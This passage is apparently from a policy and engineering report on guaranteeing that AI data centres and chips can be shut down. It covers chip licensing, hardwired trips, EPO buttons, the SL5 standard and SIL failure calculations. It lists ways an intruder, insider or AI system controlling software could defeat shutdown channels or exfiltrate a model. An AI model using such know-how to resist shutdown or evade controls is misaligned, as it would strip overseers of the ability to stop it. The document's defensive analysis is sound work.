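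Mixing schemes helps because the chip needs all its essential operations. If forged licences unlocked nine-tenths of the blocks, the tenth still locked could make the chip useless. But a failure in any one licensing scheme could stop a legitimate chip, and the authoriser would have to protect large files of secrets as well as signing keys. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip used the version without cryptography, their secrets would fill 12.5 megabytes, or 12.5 terabytes for a million chips.

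### Smart meters and solar inverters

Security engineers were arguing about remote off-switches before the current interest in AI chips. The 2010 paper *Who Controls the Off Switch?*, by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge University, examined plans to install hundreds of millions of electricity meters that suppliers could turn off remotely. Suppliers wanted the switch mainly to move non-paying customers to prepayment, but it could also help them ration electricity during shortages.

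Anderson and Fuloria warned that the same switch would give a hostile state a new way to black out a country. Previously, an attacker had to disrupt power stations or the grid, which were increasingly well defended. With smart meters, the attacker could instead target the keys and software that controlled every home's supply. The paper described a vulnerability rather than an actual attack, but the same reasoning applies to any large group of devices controlled by one authority.

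They suggested four protections: shared control, backup keys, limits on how quickly anyone could turn meters off, and a way for people to override the switch locally. Backup keys would be useful for AI chips if designers included them before manufacture. Limiting the speed of a shutdown would reduce the harm from a false order and avoid the sudden loss of demand that can disturb the grid, but it would delay a genuine emergency stop. A local override would defeat the purpose of a switch meant to work against the chip's owner.

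Shared control makes smart meters harder to turn off, because a shutoff requires several signatures. But it can make chips with a dead man's switch easier to stop, because those chips need signatures to keep running. If nine countries each held one key, then the more signatures the chips required, the fewer countries would have to refuse to sign to stop them.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must obtain to forge one | Countries that must refuse to stop the chips |
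|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

If all nine countries have to sign, any one of them can stop everyone's chips. A simple majority rule makes forgery and wrongful refusal equally difficult. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule, which would let any four of the nine stop the chips by refusing together. Ansari notes that some proposals would require several countries to agree before disabling chips, but that nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

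In November 2024 a supplier's controls disabled customers' equipment. Solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries, and showed a message that they were not allowed there.

Deye blamed an authorisation check built into the inverters. The case was tied to a commercial dispute with Sol-Ark, an American company that sold Deye's technology under its own brand and had exclusive rights in the United States. Reuters later reported that the inverters had been disabled from China but could not establish how many. Owners shared pictures of the message and Deye acknowledged the check, so the public evidence for the lockout is fairly good, but the evidence for its scale is poor.

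Locking the inverters did not require a hacker, and most owners probably knew nothing about the sales agreement. Proposals to disable AI chips that leave an approved country would use the same kind of control. The inverters are evidence that such a lock can work on equipment in ordinary use, and that it can harm customers it was not meant to target. A data centre whose chips were wrongly locked would lose far more than a household with one inverter.

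### Nvidia's objection and the replies

Nvidia opposes building in such controls. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a permanent switch outside the user's control would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Congress was then considering a bill to make chipmakers verify the location of exported chips, and Chinese regulators had just questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 processor.

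Reber accepted tools such as remote wiping on smartphones because they are optional and the user controls them. He cited as a warning the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that would have let the government decode private calls. A researcher soon found a way for users to avoid the government's access, and the plan failed. That history perhaps gives more reason to doubt that an off-switch would work against determined owners than to fear that outsiders would take it over.

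Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can disable. Supporters of hardware controls reply that the controls could increase sales. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governments might allow exports to more countries if they could check where chips were and deactivate those that smugglers had diverted. They admit that regulators would probably need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing restrictions.

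A second reply is that a licence need not be a backdoor. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator can refuse to renew permission but cannot read the owner's data or run commands on the chip. The embedded version is harder to defend on this point, because each chip must regularly send out nonces. Petrie acknowledges that operators of sites with no internet connection may fear that other data could leave by the same route.

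Chips already depend on a central authority. Nvidia signs the firmware that its processors run, so anyone who stole its signing key could do serious harm today. But an H100 with working firmware keeps running if Nvidia's servers disappear, while a licensed chip would eventually stop.

The replies are weakest on misuse by the authority itself. Thousands of blocks and well-guarded keys do not protect an owner from a regulator who refuses permission for political reasons. That concern is hard to dismiss after June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut down two models, although the order involved export controls rather than a hardware switch. Ansari considers the political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical one, because many countries would not accept another state having that much leverage.

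A country could reduce that leverage by licensing the chips on its own territory. It could then stop a domestic company's data centre without asking a foreign government. But domestic licensing would not restrain a government that wanted to keep its own dangerous project running, and restraining such a government is one of the main reasons for proposing hardware controls in international agreements.

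## Physical safeguards that software cannot override

Off-switches built into AI chips would depend on signing keys, a licensing service and circuits that no manufacturer has yet put on sale. Industrial plants have much older ways to force a stop, using wires, springs and padlocks. These work even if an intruder controls every computer on the site, as long as no computer sits between the danger and the device that stops the equipment. A red stop button can fail to meet this condition if it only sends a request to a controller.

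### Hardwired trip circuits

The simplest hardwired trip circuit is a loop of wire that carries current through a stop button, a temperature switch and an electromagnet. The electromagnet holds a heavy switch, called a contactor, closed against a spring, and the contactor supplies power to the machine. If the button or the temperature switch opens, the current stops, the electromagnet releases and the spring disconnects the machine. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". A cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button, so the circuit is fail-safe if the machine is safe when off.

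A controller can have its own switch in the same loop. The machine then runs only if

button closed AND temperature switch closed AND controller's switch closed.

Malicious software can change only the last condition, so it can stop the machine unnecessarily but can't keep it running after someone has pressed the button. If the button instead sends a signal to a PLC that controls the stop, an intruder who rewrites the PLC's program can disable the button. The two kinds of button look identical, so an inspector has to trace the wiring to tell them apart.

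Many breakers have a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker when it receives power. If a wire breaks or the control battery goes flat, the coil can't open the breaker, and nobody may notice until they need it to. An undervoltage release opens the breaker when the release loses power. This makes a shutdown more certain, but a brief dip in the release's supply can also turn off a data hall that has no fault.

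Even a de-energise-to-trip circuit can fail. The contactor's contacts can weld together, so designers often put two contactors in series. A technician may also bridge a switch with wire to keep the machine running during a repair, then forget to remove the wire.

### Mechanical devices, keys and one-way links

In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc against an opening while the fluid pushes the other way. When the fluid pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens. The fluid's pressure both triggers the valve and supplies the force to open it, so a false reading on a screen does not affect whether the valve opens.

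A mechanical overspeed trip works on the same principle. A spring holds a small weight against an engine's rotating shaft. The outward force on the weight is

force = mass × radius × (rotation speed)².

At 10% above normal speed, the outward force on the weight in an overspeed trip is 1.1² = 1.21 times its usual value. If the maker has set the spring to give way at that point, the weight moves outwards and strikes a latch that cuts off the fuel. Reisinger (2022), in *Die Grenzen der Digitalisierung*, recommends mechanical speed limits with Stuxnet in mind, along with mechanical gauges that people can compare with the digital readings. But each mechanical device responds to only one condition, so an overspeed trip won't protect an engine that has lost its coolant.

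A key switch can block changes to a controller's program, unless staff leave it in the wrong position, as they did before the Triton attack. Software cannot override the switch if turning the key breaks the circuit needed to write to the controller's memory. But if the controller's firmware only reads the key's position, altered firmware could ignore it.

A data diode, the one-way link that Knight recommends, is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so the receiving side cannot send light back. The diode does not protect against a laptop that a contractor carries past it or a forgotten second connection.

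Staff can open a breaker by hand without a signal, but many large breakers also have a motor that lets a control room close them again. To prevent that, staff can withdraw the breaker from its cabinet, which leaves a physical gap in the circuit, and lock it in that position. They can keep a generator off by disconnecting its starting battery, closing a manual fuel valve and padlocking its output breaker open. Factories routinely use such locks, and each worker keeps the only key to their own padlock until they are clear of the machine.

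Some sites also use trapped keys. The lock on one breaker releases its key only when the breaker is open, and a second device will not operate without that key. An authority enforcing a shutdown could hold the key, but an owner could cut the lock or bring in another generator.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine from the 1980s, shows the danger of replacing hardware interlocks with software. The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

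The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on its computer to prevent overdoses, while the earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits that prevented them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) attributes the accidents to both the software's faults and the lack of hardware to catch them.

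The Therac-20's software had one of the same faults. On that machine it blew fuses, which annoyed the staff but did not hurt patients. Years of safe use had made the older software look reliable, although the hardware was providing part of the safety. A data centre's owner could make the same mistake by removing a mechanical trip because it has never been triggered.

According to Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the manufacturer's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out the software, although the machine relied on it for nearly all of its safety. When problems began, investigators examined only the hardware. The eventual repairs included a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against many software errors and hardware failures.

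The Therac-25 accidents were not attacks, but they bear on sabotage because a circuit that measures radiation responds to the dose, whether a programming mistake or an intruder caused it. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson finds that designers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants often still replace hardware interlocks with software. Where they keep the hardware, software often controls it. Solid-state transformers are also making data centres more reliant on software for protection.

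### Danzig's case for non-digital backups

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in his 2014 report *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* that the most important systems should give up some of the benefits of computers. He wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and its summary appears in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*.

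Danzig argued that the features that make digital systems useful also make them insecure. Communication lets intruders in as well as helping colleagues work together, and complexity hides flaws while adding abilities. Because a computer readily follows new instructions, a small change can turn it against its owner. Ordinary defences help, but Danzig thought that they could never give complete protection and that most users would buy less protection than they could.

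Danzig therefore proposed that key systems have unneeded functions removed, people and non-digital parts added, different kinds of digital backup, and equipment designed to lose its abilities gradually. He also proposed that regulators leave less critical systems alone. His slides from the following year, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2015), state more bluntly that the starting point is to presume critical systems are vulnerable.

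He made a limited claim for analogue equipment, which works through continuous physical quantities such as pressure or voltage instead of digital code. He told Walsh (2015), in *Danzig*, that it would not prevent break-ins or protect secrets. Its value is that it stops an attacker who controls a machine from also controlling what the operators know about it, which would have helped the operators at Natanz.

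Danzig also suggested adding human review to automatic processes. A computer could normally issue new passwords by itself, but a person would have to review the requests if ten times the usual number arrived. The same idea could apply to a data centre that suddenly receives commands to restart all its generators. Danzig conceded that a determined attacker with large resources could get around such measures, though perhaps more slowly and visibly.

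*Giving Up On Cybersecurity*, a law review essay, calls this approach "low-tech redundancy" because it plans for the digital defences to fail. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who had worked at the Pentagon's research agency, said in 2016 that analogue backups across the whole US grid would be prohibitively expensive. Cost is a weaker objection to protecting a few points in one building, such as the output of each UPS.

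### Choosing where to use them

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora test, has a method for deciding which equipment most needs this kind of protection, called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). The lab says CCE starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a network will get in. The next step is to work out how much harm the attacker could do.

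*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) divides the work into four phases. In the first, engineers and security staff agree on how much harm would be intolerable and which systems to examine. An outage of a company's transmission equipment might count as intolerable, for example, if it would cost more than $1 million to fix. The team lists events that could cause that much harm, including ones known from accidents and natural disasters, and removes those that a cyberattack could not cause.

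The team assumes that the attacker already has every password, physical access, the necessary equipment and a good understanding of the process. It does not estimate how likely an attack is. It scores each event on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage, how widely the vulnerable technology is used, safety, cost and whether staff could trust the system again after repairing it. Scores are usually 0 for no effect, 1 for low, 3 for medium and 5 for high.

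In the second phase, the team maps the systems involved in the worst events and looks for "unverified trust", places where one part relies on another without checking it. In the third, the team works out what an attacker would need to know and gain access to. In the fourth, it tries to change the engineering or procedures so that the physical effect is impossible. Where that can't be done, the team uses its findings from the third phase to detect an attacker's preparations.

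A review of this kind at Google's London site might have found that both generator controllers relied on the same sensors. The method also suits owners who fear losing equipment that is slow to replace. Reisinger quotes the chief executive of a Florida power company as saying that disruption was manageable but the destruction of equipment such as transformers was not.

CCE fits shutdown guarantees less well, because its scores are based on the services that an organisation wants to keep running. If a data centre kept running after an order to stop, that failure would score zero for length of outage. Anyone using CCE to assess an off-switch would have to include "the site keeps running" as a harmful event from the start.

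Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, liked much of CCE but was disappointed that it is not primarily a way to reduce consequences. Only the last of its four phases changes any equipment, and that phase allows detection as a fallback. Freeman and colleagues do put engineering changes first there, so the criticism is fairest when a company does the analysis and then buys only monitoring software.

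### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Congress took up the idea of non-digital safeguards after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), observed that the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not still relied on manual equipment more than most American utilities do. Senator Angus King and several colleagues introduced the first version of the bill in 2016. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital Always Better* cites the bill and Danzig's proposal as signs that people were beginning to take the risks of digital controls seriously.

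The bill called for a two-year pilot in which national laboratories would work with volunteer energy companies. Under an earlier version, in the U.S. *Senate Report 115-246*, they were to evaluate "analog and nondigital control systems", single-purpose controls, and physical controls. The 2019 version authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. It gave no agency new power to regulate. By comparison, the Energy Department had spent more than $210 million on cybersecurity research for energy systems between 2010 and early 2017.

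The measure became law as part of the defence authorisation act for 2020. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the main results: a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for the control systems of electricity companies, and 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems. It describes the final report as "coming soon".

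These documents are useful, and CESER (2026), the five-year plan from the department's energy security office, still includes cyber-informed engineering among the office's capabilities. But the programme's main results do not include a test of an analogue or mechanical safeguard at a working site. The programme therefore provides little evidence about how well such safeguards work, what they cost to install or how often they cause unwanted stops.

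### The safeguards in a data centre

In an AI data centre, the most useful place for a hardwired stop is between the UPS and the racks, with another switch for any racks that have their own batteries. The costs in the table are estimates based on judgement, because owners rarely publish figures.

| Safeguard | Harm or failed shutdown it addresses | Main cost | What still defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
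| Hardwired trip after the UPS | Servers keep running on batteries or generators after an order to stop | More accidental outages; adding it to an existing site may require a shutdown | A bypass left after maintenance, welded contacts or a faulty batch of parts |
| Relief valves and overspeed trips | False commands damage pipes, chillers or engines | Low, and some equipment already has them | Corrosion, wrong settings or years without a test |
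| Key switches on controllers | An intruder rewrites the programs for pumps or generators | A visit to each controller for every update | A key left in the wrong position, or firmware that ignores it |
| One-way data links | An intruder crosses from the office network to the building controls | Loss of remote maintenance and remote shutdown | A contractor's laptop, a supplier's compromised update or a forgotten connection |
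| Hand-operated breakers | Compromised software blocks the shutdown command | Trained staff on site at all hours | Staff who refuse, or who have never practised |
| Locks on breakers and generators | Somebody restarts the site after a shutdown | Slower recovery from a mistaken order | Spare keys, cutting tools or a hired generator |
| Non-digital gauges | Screens show normal readings during an attack | Regular rounds by staff | Nobody reads them, or they drift out of adjustment |

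Exploiting most of these weaknesses requires a person at the site, or someone who supplied its equipment. The safeguards turn a remote attack into a physical one, which is harder to carry out from another country but easier for an employee. In a 2026 survey of data-centre managers by the trade association AFCOM, 61% ranked human threats, from inside or outside the organisation, among their top concerns. Ransomware came second with 58%, and this was the first time in ten years that human threats had overtaken it.

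Neglect may be a bigger problem than malice. A PLC can report its own faults, but a seized valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it. Testing a trip on the UPS output also turns off the servers that the UPS powers, so an owner who wants continuous service has a reason to delay the test.

### Emergency power-off buttons

A device that makes stopping more certain usually makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each of three temperature switches opens by mistake once every 30 years on average. If any one of them can stop a hall, the hall will stop falsely about once every ten years. If all three must open together, false stops almost disappear, but one stuck switch can prevent a real stop. Plants often compromise by requiring two out of three, so that one faulty switch can neither cause a stop nor prevent one. The switches still need to fail independently, because the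 same wrong setting on all three would defeat the arrangement.

Data-centre owners have argued for decades about this conflict as it applies to the emergency power-off (EPO) button. Pressing it cuts power to the equipment in a room, including anything fed by a UPS. The button is mainly for firefighters, who need to know that the power is off before they spray water or cut into a wall. In many installations it trips the breakers through its own wiring, so it is the closest thing most data centres have to a hardwired off-switch.

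The US National Electrical Code's rules on EPOs in computer rooms, in Article 645, are optional, though people often assume that the code requires an EPO in every computer room. An owner who follows them may use more flexible wiring, for example under a raised floor. In return, the room must have a means of disconnecting all its electronic equipment and its dedicated cooling and ventilation, and of separating any UPS batteries in the room from the equipment they feed. Authorised staff and emergency crews must be able to reach the controls easily during a fire. The code allows a single control for both the equipment and the cooling, and permits extra measures against accidental use.

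Recent editions also let owners of "critical operations data systems" leave out the remote buttons if they have an approved procedure for removing the power, qualified staff always available to guide emergency crews, smoke detection and a suitable fire-suppression system. States and cities adopt different editions and add their own amendments, so the rules vary from site to site. Staff can still shut down an exempt data centre by hand, but this takes longer and they must know the procedure and be willing to follow it.

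Operators have good reasons to want the exemption. Visitors have mistaken EPO buttons for door releases, and a wiring fault can cut power just as pressing the button does. A site with two complete power paths may have connected both to one button, which makes the button a single point of failure. Even a brief loss of power can cause a long outage, as it did at Google's London site.

A deliberate press can be as harmful as an accidental one. In April 2007, a contractor who had lost his computer access at California's grid operator broke the glass over an emergency power-off (EPO) button and shut down the operator's data centre. The state did not lose power, but specialists needed hours to restore the computers. The button worked even though the contractor could no longer log in, which is encouraging evidence that such hardware can serve as a reliable off-switch. The incident also shows why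 physical access to the button needs to be controlled.

Owners can reduce mistakes with a hinged cover, a clear label and an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover. They can also give each zone its own button, so that one press stops one row and not the whole building. These measures delay a person in a hurry by only a few seconds. A locked cabinet or a rule that two people must act together protects better against a disgruntled employee, but the two-person rule could fail in an emergency if the second person is missing.

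An emergency power-off (EPO) system does not stop anyone from turning a site back on, so an authority enforcing a long shutdown would still need locks and people to watch them.

### What the SL5 standard requires of buildings

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding public proposal for protecting AI sites, and it mainly concerns controlling where people and data can go. Security Level 5, or SL5, means protection that could plausibly defeat the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. The term comes from a 2024 RAND report on preventing the theft of AI models. The standard was published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, after workshops with AI developers, data-centre companies and security specialists. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

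The draft covers measures that take years to arrange. It requires developers to keep their most sensitive systems in "Red Zones", hardened rooms based on US rules for handling classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and pipes and power cables must not leave gaps in it. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocked doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and wireless devices are not allowed inside.

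The network inside has no connection to outside networks. Computers that hold a protected model sit in a further enclosure, where hardware limits how quickly data can leave. This cap resembles a mechanical speed limit, because it should hold even if an intruder or the AI system controls all the software behind it. A two-terabyte model, which could leave over a ten-gigabit connection in less than half an hour, would need much longer at one megabit per second:

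2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

The draft leaves each organisation to set its own limit. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the results that legitimately have to leave. It also rules out some ways of training one model across several sites, unless staff carry encrypted storage devices between them.

Where protected traffic travels between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Petrie recommends the same defence against common-cause failure for chips. The second device again makes a stoppage more likely. If each device blocks all traffic when it fails, two in a row will interrupt the connection about twice as often as one. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices as an open question.

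This kind of physical security can also hinder a shutdown. An outside authority could not send a stop command into a network with no external connections, and its officials could not enter a Red Zone without escorts from the company they were trying to stop. Putting a breaker outside the zone would let them cut the power without going in, but a saboteur could also reach the breaker more easily. The NIST rules that the draft builds on advise organisations to consider the risk of delay before requiring two people to approve an action that may be urgent.

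The draft covers power and cooling in much less detail. It calls for clean power supplies that do not leak information, but does not settle how far separate Red Zones may share electricity, cooling and fire suppression. Two well-guarded rooms that depend on one chiller plant could therefore fail together. This version also includes no measures specifically for a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, though later versions probably will.

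It adds no requirement for a hardwired shutdown either. NIST's wider catalogue of security controls includes an emergency power shut-off, protected against unauthorised use. The finished SL5 standard is meant to build on government rules that draw on that catalogue. NIST's separate draft on AI data-centre security was open for comments until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The finished SL5 standard or the NIST draft could still specify where the shut-off must act.

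## How to calculate and test a shutdown guarantee

A shutdown guarantee is a claim that particular computing equipment will stop on command and stay stopped, even if an intruder or an AI system controls its software. Governments are starting to ask for something similar. In November 2026, California's governor recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, along with "verified" containment protocols, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

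Chemical plants and refineries have long had emergency shutdown systems, and safety engineers have a standard way to calculate how reliable those systems are. The method works well for equipment that wears out, but much less well when somebody is trying to defeat it.

### Safety integrity levels

The calculation produces a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function fails when needed. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training guide from an industry group, gives the levels for functions that plants rarely need.

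| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from the sensor or button to the device that stops the process. A manufacturer may sell a controller as suitable for SIL 3, but if the breaker it trips fails once in 50 attempts, the function reaches only SIL 1.

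The guide calculates the risk reduction from a system that closes valves when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Three sensors vote, computer modules make the decision, and either of two valves can stop the flow. The first calculation gives a 777-fold reduction in risk. Allowing for more shared faults lowers this to 717, and allowing for imperfect tests lowers it to 295. The valves account for about 80% of the remaining chance of failure, and the computer modules for less than 0.1%.

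An attacker would probably reverse that ranking. The safety controller, which contributes almost nothing to the calculated risk, may be the easiest part to sabotage remotely. Nobody can reprogram a valve from another country, but the intruders behind Triton altered the software of safety controllers.

### One channel and two

Suppose a single shutdown channel, such as a controller that trips a breaker, develops dangerous, undetected faults at a rate (λ) of 10⁻⁶ an hour, or about one every 114 years. A fault is "dangerous" if the channel would fail to stop the equipment, and "undetected" if nobody would know about it until a test or a real emergency. This rate is realistic for industrial hardware. The 61508 Association's example uses half this rate for a pressure sensor and about twice this rate for a valve assembly.

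Staff test the channel once a year and repair any fault they find. The time between tests (T) is therefore 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that the channel is broken is close to zero. It rises steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average is

λT ÷ 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044.

That is about one failure in 230 emergencies, which falls within SIL 2. The exact formula contains an exponential, but Control Global considers the simpler version a good approximation when λT is below 0.1, and here λT is about 0.009.

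Now add a second channel that can also stop the equipment by itself. If the two failed independently, the chance of finding both broken would average (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.00003. In practice, common-cause failures can disable both at once, for example if they came from the same faulty batch. Engineers represent the share of faults that do this with a fraction called beta (β). With β at 10%, the probability of failure on demand is

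((1 − β) × λT)² ÷ 3 + β × λT ÷ 2 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046.

The second channel makes the function nearly ten times more reliable and raises it to SIL 3. Common-cause failures make up about 95% of the remaining probability of failure, so a third channel of the same type would help very little.

### Proof tests

A proof test is a planned test for hidden faults. The formulas above assume that it finds all of them, but few tests do. In the 61508 Association's example, the valve test finds only 85% of dangerous faults because it doesn't check for internal leaks. The other 15% stay in the valve until somebody replaces or fully overhauls it.

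Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial controls, adds a term for the faults that tests miss. If C is the share of faults that the test finds and L is the equipment's lifetime, one channel's probability of failure is

C × λT ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × λL ÷ 2.

With 85% coverage and a lifetime of 15 years, the single channel's figure rises from 0.0044 to about 0.014, which drops the channel from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The two-channel figure roughly triples, to 0.0015.

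A data centre could easily have the same gap. Staff might press the stop button and check that the signal reaches the breaker, without letting the breaker open. That test would find a cut wire but miss a jammed breaker. Refineries make a similar compromise when they move a shutdown valve only part of the way. This shows that the valve isn't stuck but not that it would close fully, so they still have to do the complete test from time to time.

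Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains that the international standard for process plants requires owners to use the failure calculation to decide how often to test. To reduce a single channel's probability of failure to 0.001, staff would have to test it every 2,000 hours, or about every 12 weeks, even if the test found every fault.

### What an attacker does to the number

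These formulas treat faults as random, but an attacker can choose when to strike. On the day before a test, the single channel's chance of being broken is about 0.009 instead of 0.0044, which only doubles the risk. Disabling both channels together is much worse, and a capable attacker would aim for that.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker controls both channels when the order to stop arrives. The probability of failure becomes

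0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00046 ≈ 0.05.

The system is now about 110 times less reliable than the hardware calculation suggested, and it has fallen from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Better components would make almost no difference. A hardwired trip or another non-programmable channel would help far more. If it fails 1% of the time and shares nothing with the other two, all three fail with probability

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

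All these inputs are illustrative. The 1% is at least plausible for a mechanical device, since the 61508 Association's failure rate for a valve assembly would give 0.9% with a perfect yearly test. But nobody has a sound way to estimate the 5%. Engineers get failure rates by counting faults in large numbers of similar devices. Too few attacks are known for this to work, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one site may work at every site with the same controller. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifying emergency responses, against both human error and exploitation by AI, as a significant challenge.

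The table shows how much depends on the guess.

| Chance that an attacker controls both programmable channels | Failure probability with those two channels | Failure probability with an independent non-programmable channel added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00046 | 0.000005 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.01 |

The last row is the most useful because it doesn't depend on a guess about the attacker's chances. Even if the attacker controls both programmable channels, the third still works 99 times out of 100. An owner who wants a defensible claim should quote that failure probability of 0.01 rather than the more impressive 0.0005.

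The 1% still assumes that the third channel is independent. An employee with access to all three channels could disable them together. If there were a 1% chance of that, the risk would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.01, and the insider would account for nearly all of it.

### Running the test

A calculation cannot reveal a cable that is missing from the drawings. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to shut the equipment down and see what keeps running.

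A shutdown guarantee should be specific enough that a test could prove it false. "The site has a kill switch" is too vague, but this version can be tested: "Within ten minutes of an order, every AI processor in this building will stop, and it will stay off for 30 days, even if an intruder controls the building management system and the server-management network." The ten minutes should include the time it takes to reach the person who has to act, so the test should begin with a telephone call, preferably at night.

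Next, engineers trace everything that could keep the processors running or block the shutdown order. They need to find every grid feed, battery, generator and turbine, and identify which shutdown channels share a program, sensor, power supply or maintenance laptop.

Drawings may be wrong or deliberately incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, visits some facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or piping. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks for data centres, which could otherwise conceal undeclared computers. Inspectors could also look for undeclared power cables during these visits.

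Some published proposals skip this stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that complete shutdown "remains reliable" when monitoring fails, because the operator of a controlled facility can cut power to all its chips from a single point. A site with two power paths and batteries in its racks may have no such point, and any such point can also fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the task more carefully as unplugging both the primary and the backup supply.

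Staff then trip the real equipment while the servers are busy, the batteries are charged and the generators are ready to start. Testing an idle hall with flat batteries would prove much less. A second team should use the site's ordinary controls to try to keep the servers running, because the guarantee is supposed to hold against compromised software. If that team succeeds, the shutdown depends on software that an intruder could control.

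### Measurements the site cannot alter

Screens can show false readings, as they did at Natanz, so the people checking a shutdown need instruments of their own.

A power meter is the most obvious choice. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) study whether a tamper-evident meter belonging to an outside verifier could distinguish a site that is training a model from one that is only running finished models. In simulations, a fairly simple meter usually could, but they have not tried the method at a real data centre. Detecting whether the processors are on at all should be easier.

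A meter on the grid connection reads zero as soon as the grid breaker opens, even if batteries and generators are powering every rack. Kimpson and colleagues recommend placing a meter between any energy storage and the processors. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meter has to be closer to the chips.

A low reading can also hide a lot of computing. By Scher and Thiergart's estimate, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. If a large site still draws 500 kilowatts after a shutdown, supposedly for lights, pumps and door locks, that is enough for

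500 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 380 processors.

Separate meters for the racks and for the rest of the building would remove most of this doubt. Inspectors could also use thermal cameras, check whether the cooling water is still carrying heat away, or walk through the hall. Scher and Thiergart point out very simple ways to show that AI chips are not running, such as taking them out of the servers and stacking them on a table.

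Cameras let inspectors watch equipment when they aren't there. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 of them, along with over 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened or moved something. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not commercially available. The report found an ordinary security camera that seemed suitable, but it could not confirm that the camera's record of when and where each image was taken can be trusted.

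Inspectors can visit data centres now, but Ansari notes that this takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware. Its designers do not think that level is feasible yet.

### Counting the chips

Turning off every chip in a hall achieves little if somebody moved a tenth of them the week before, so inspectors need a register of the chips that should be there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to update such a register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. It would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could remove working chips by reporting them as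 scrap.

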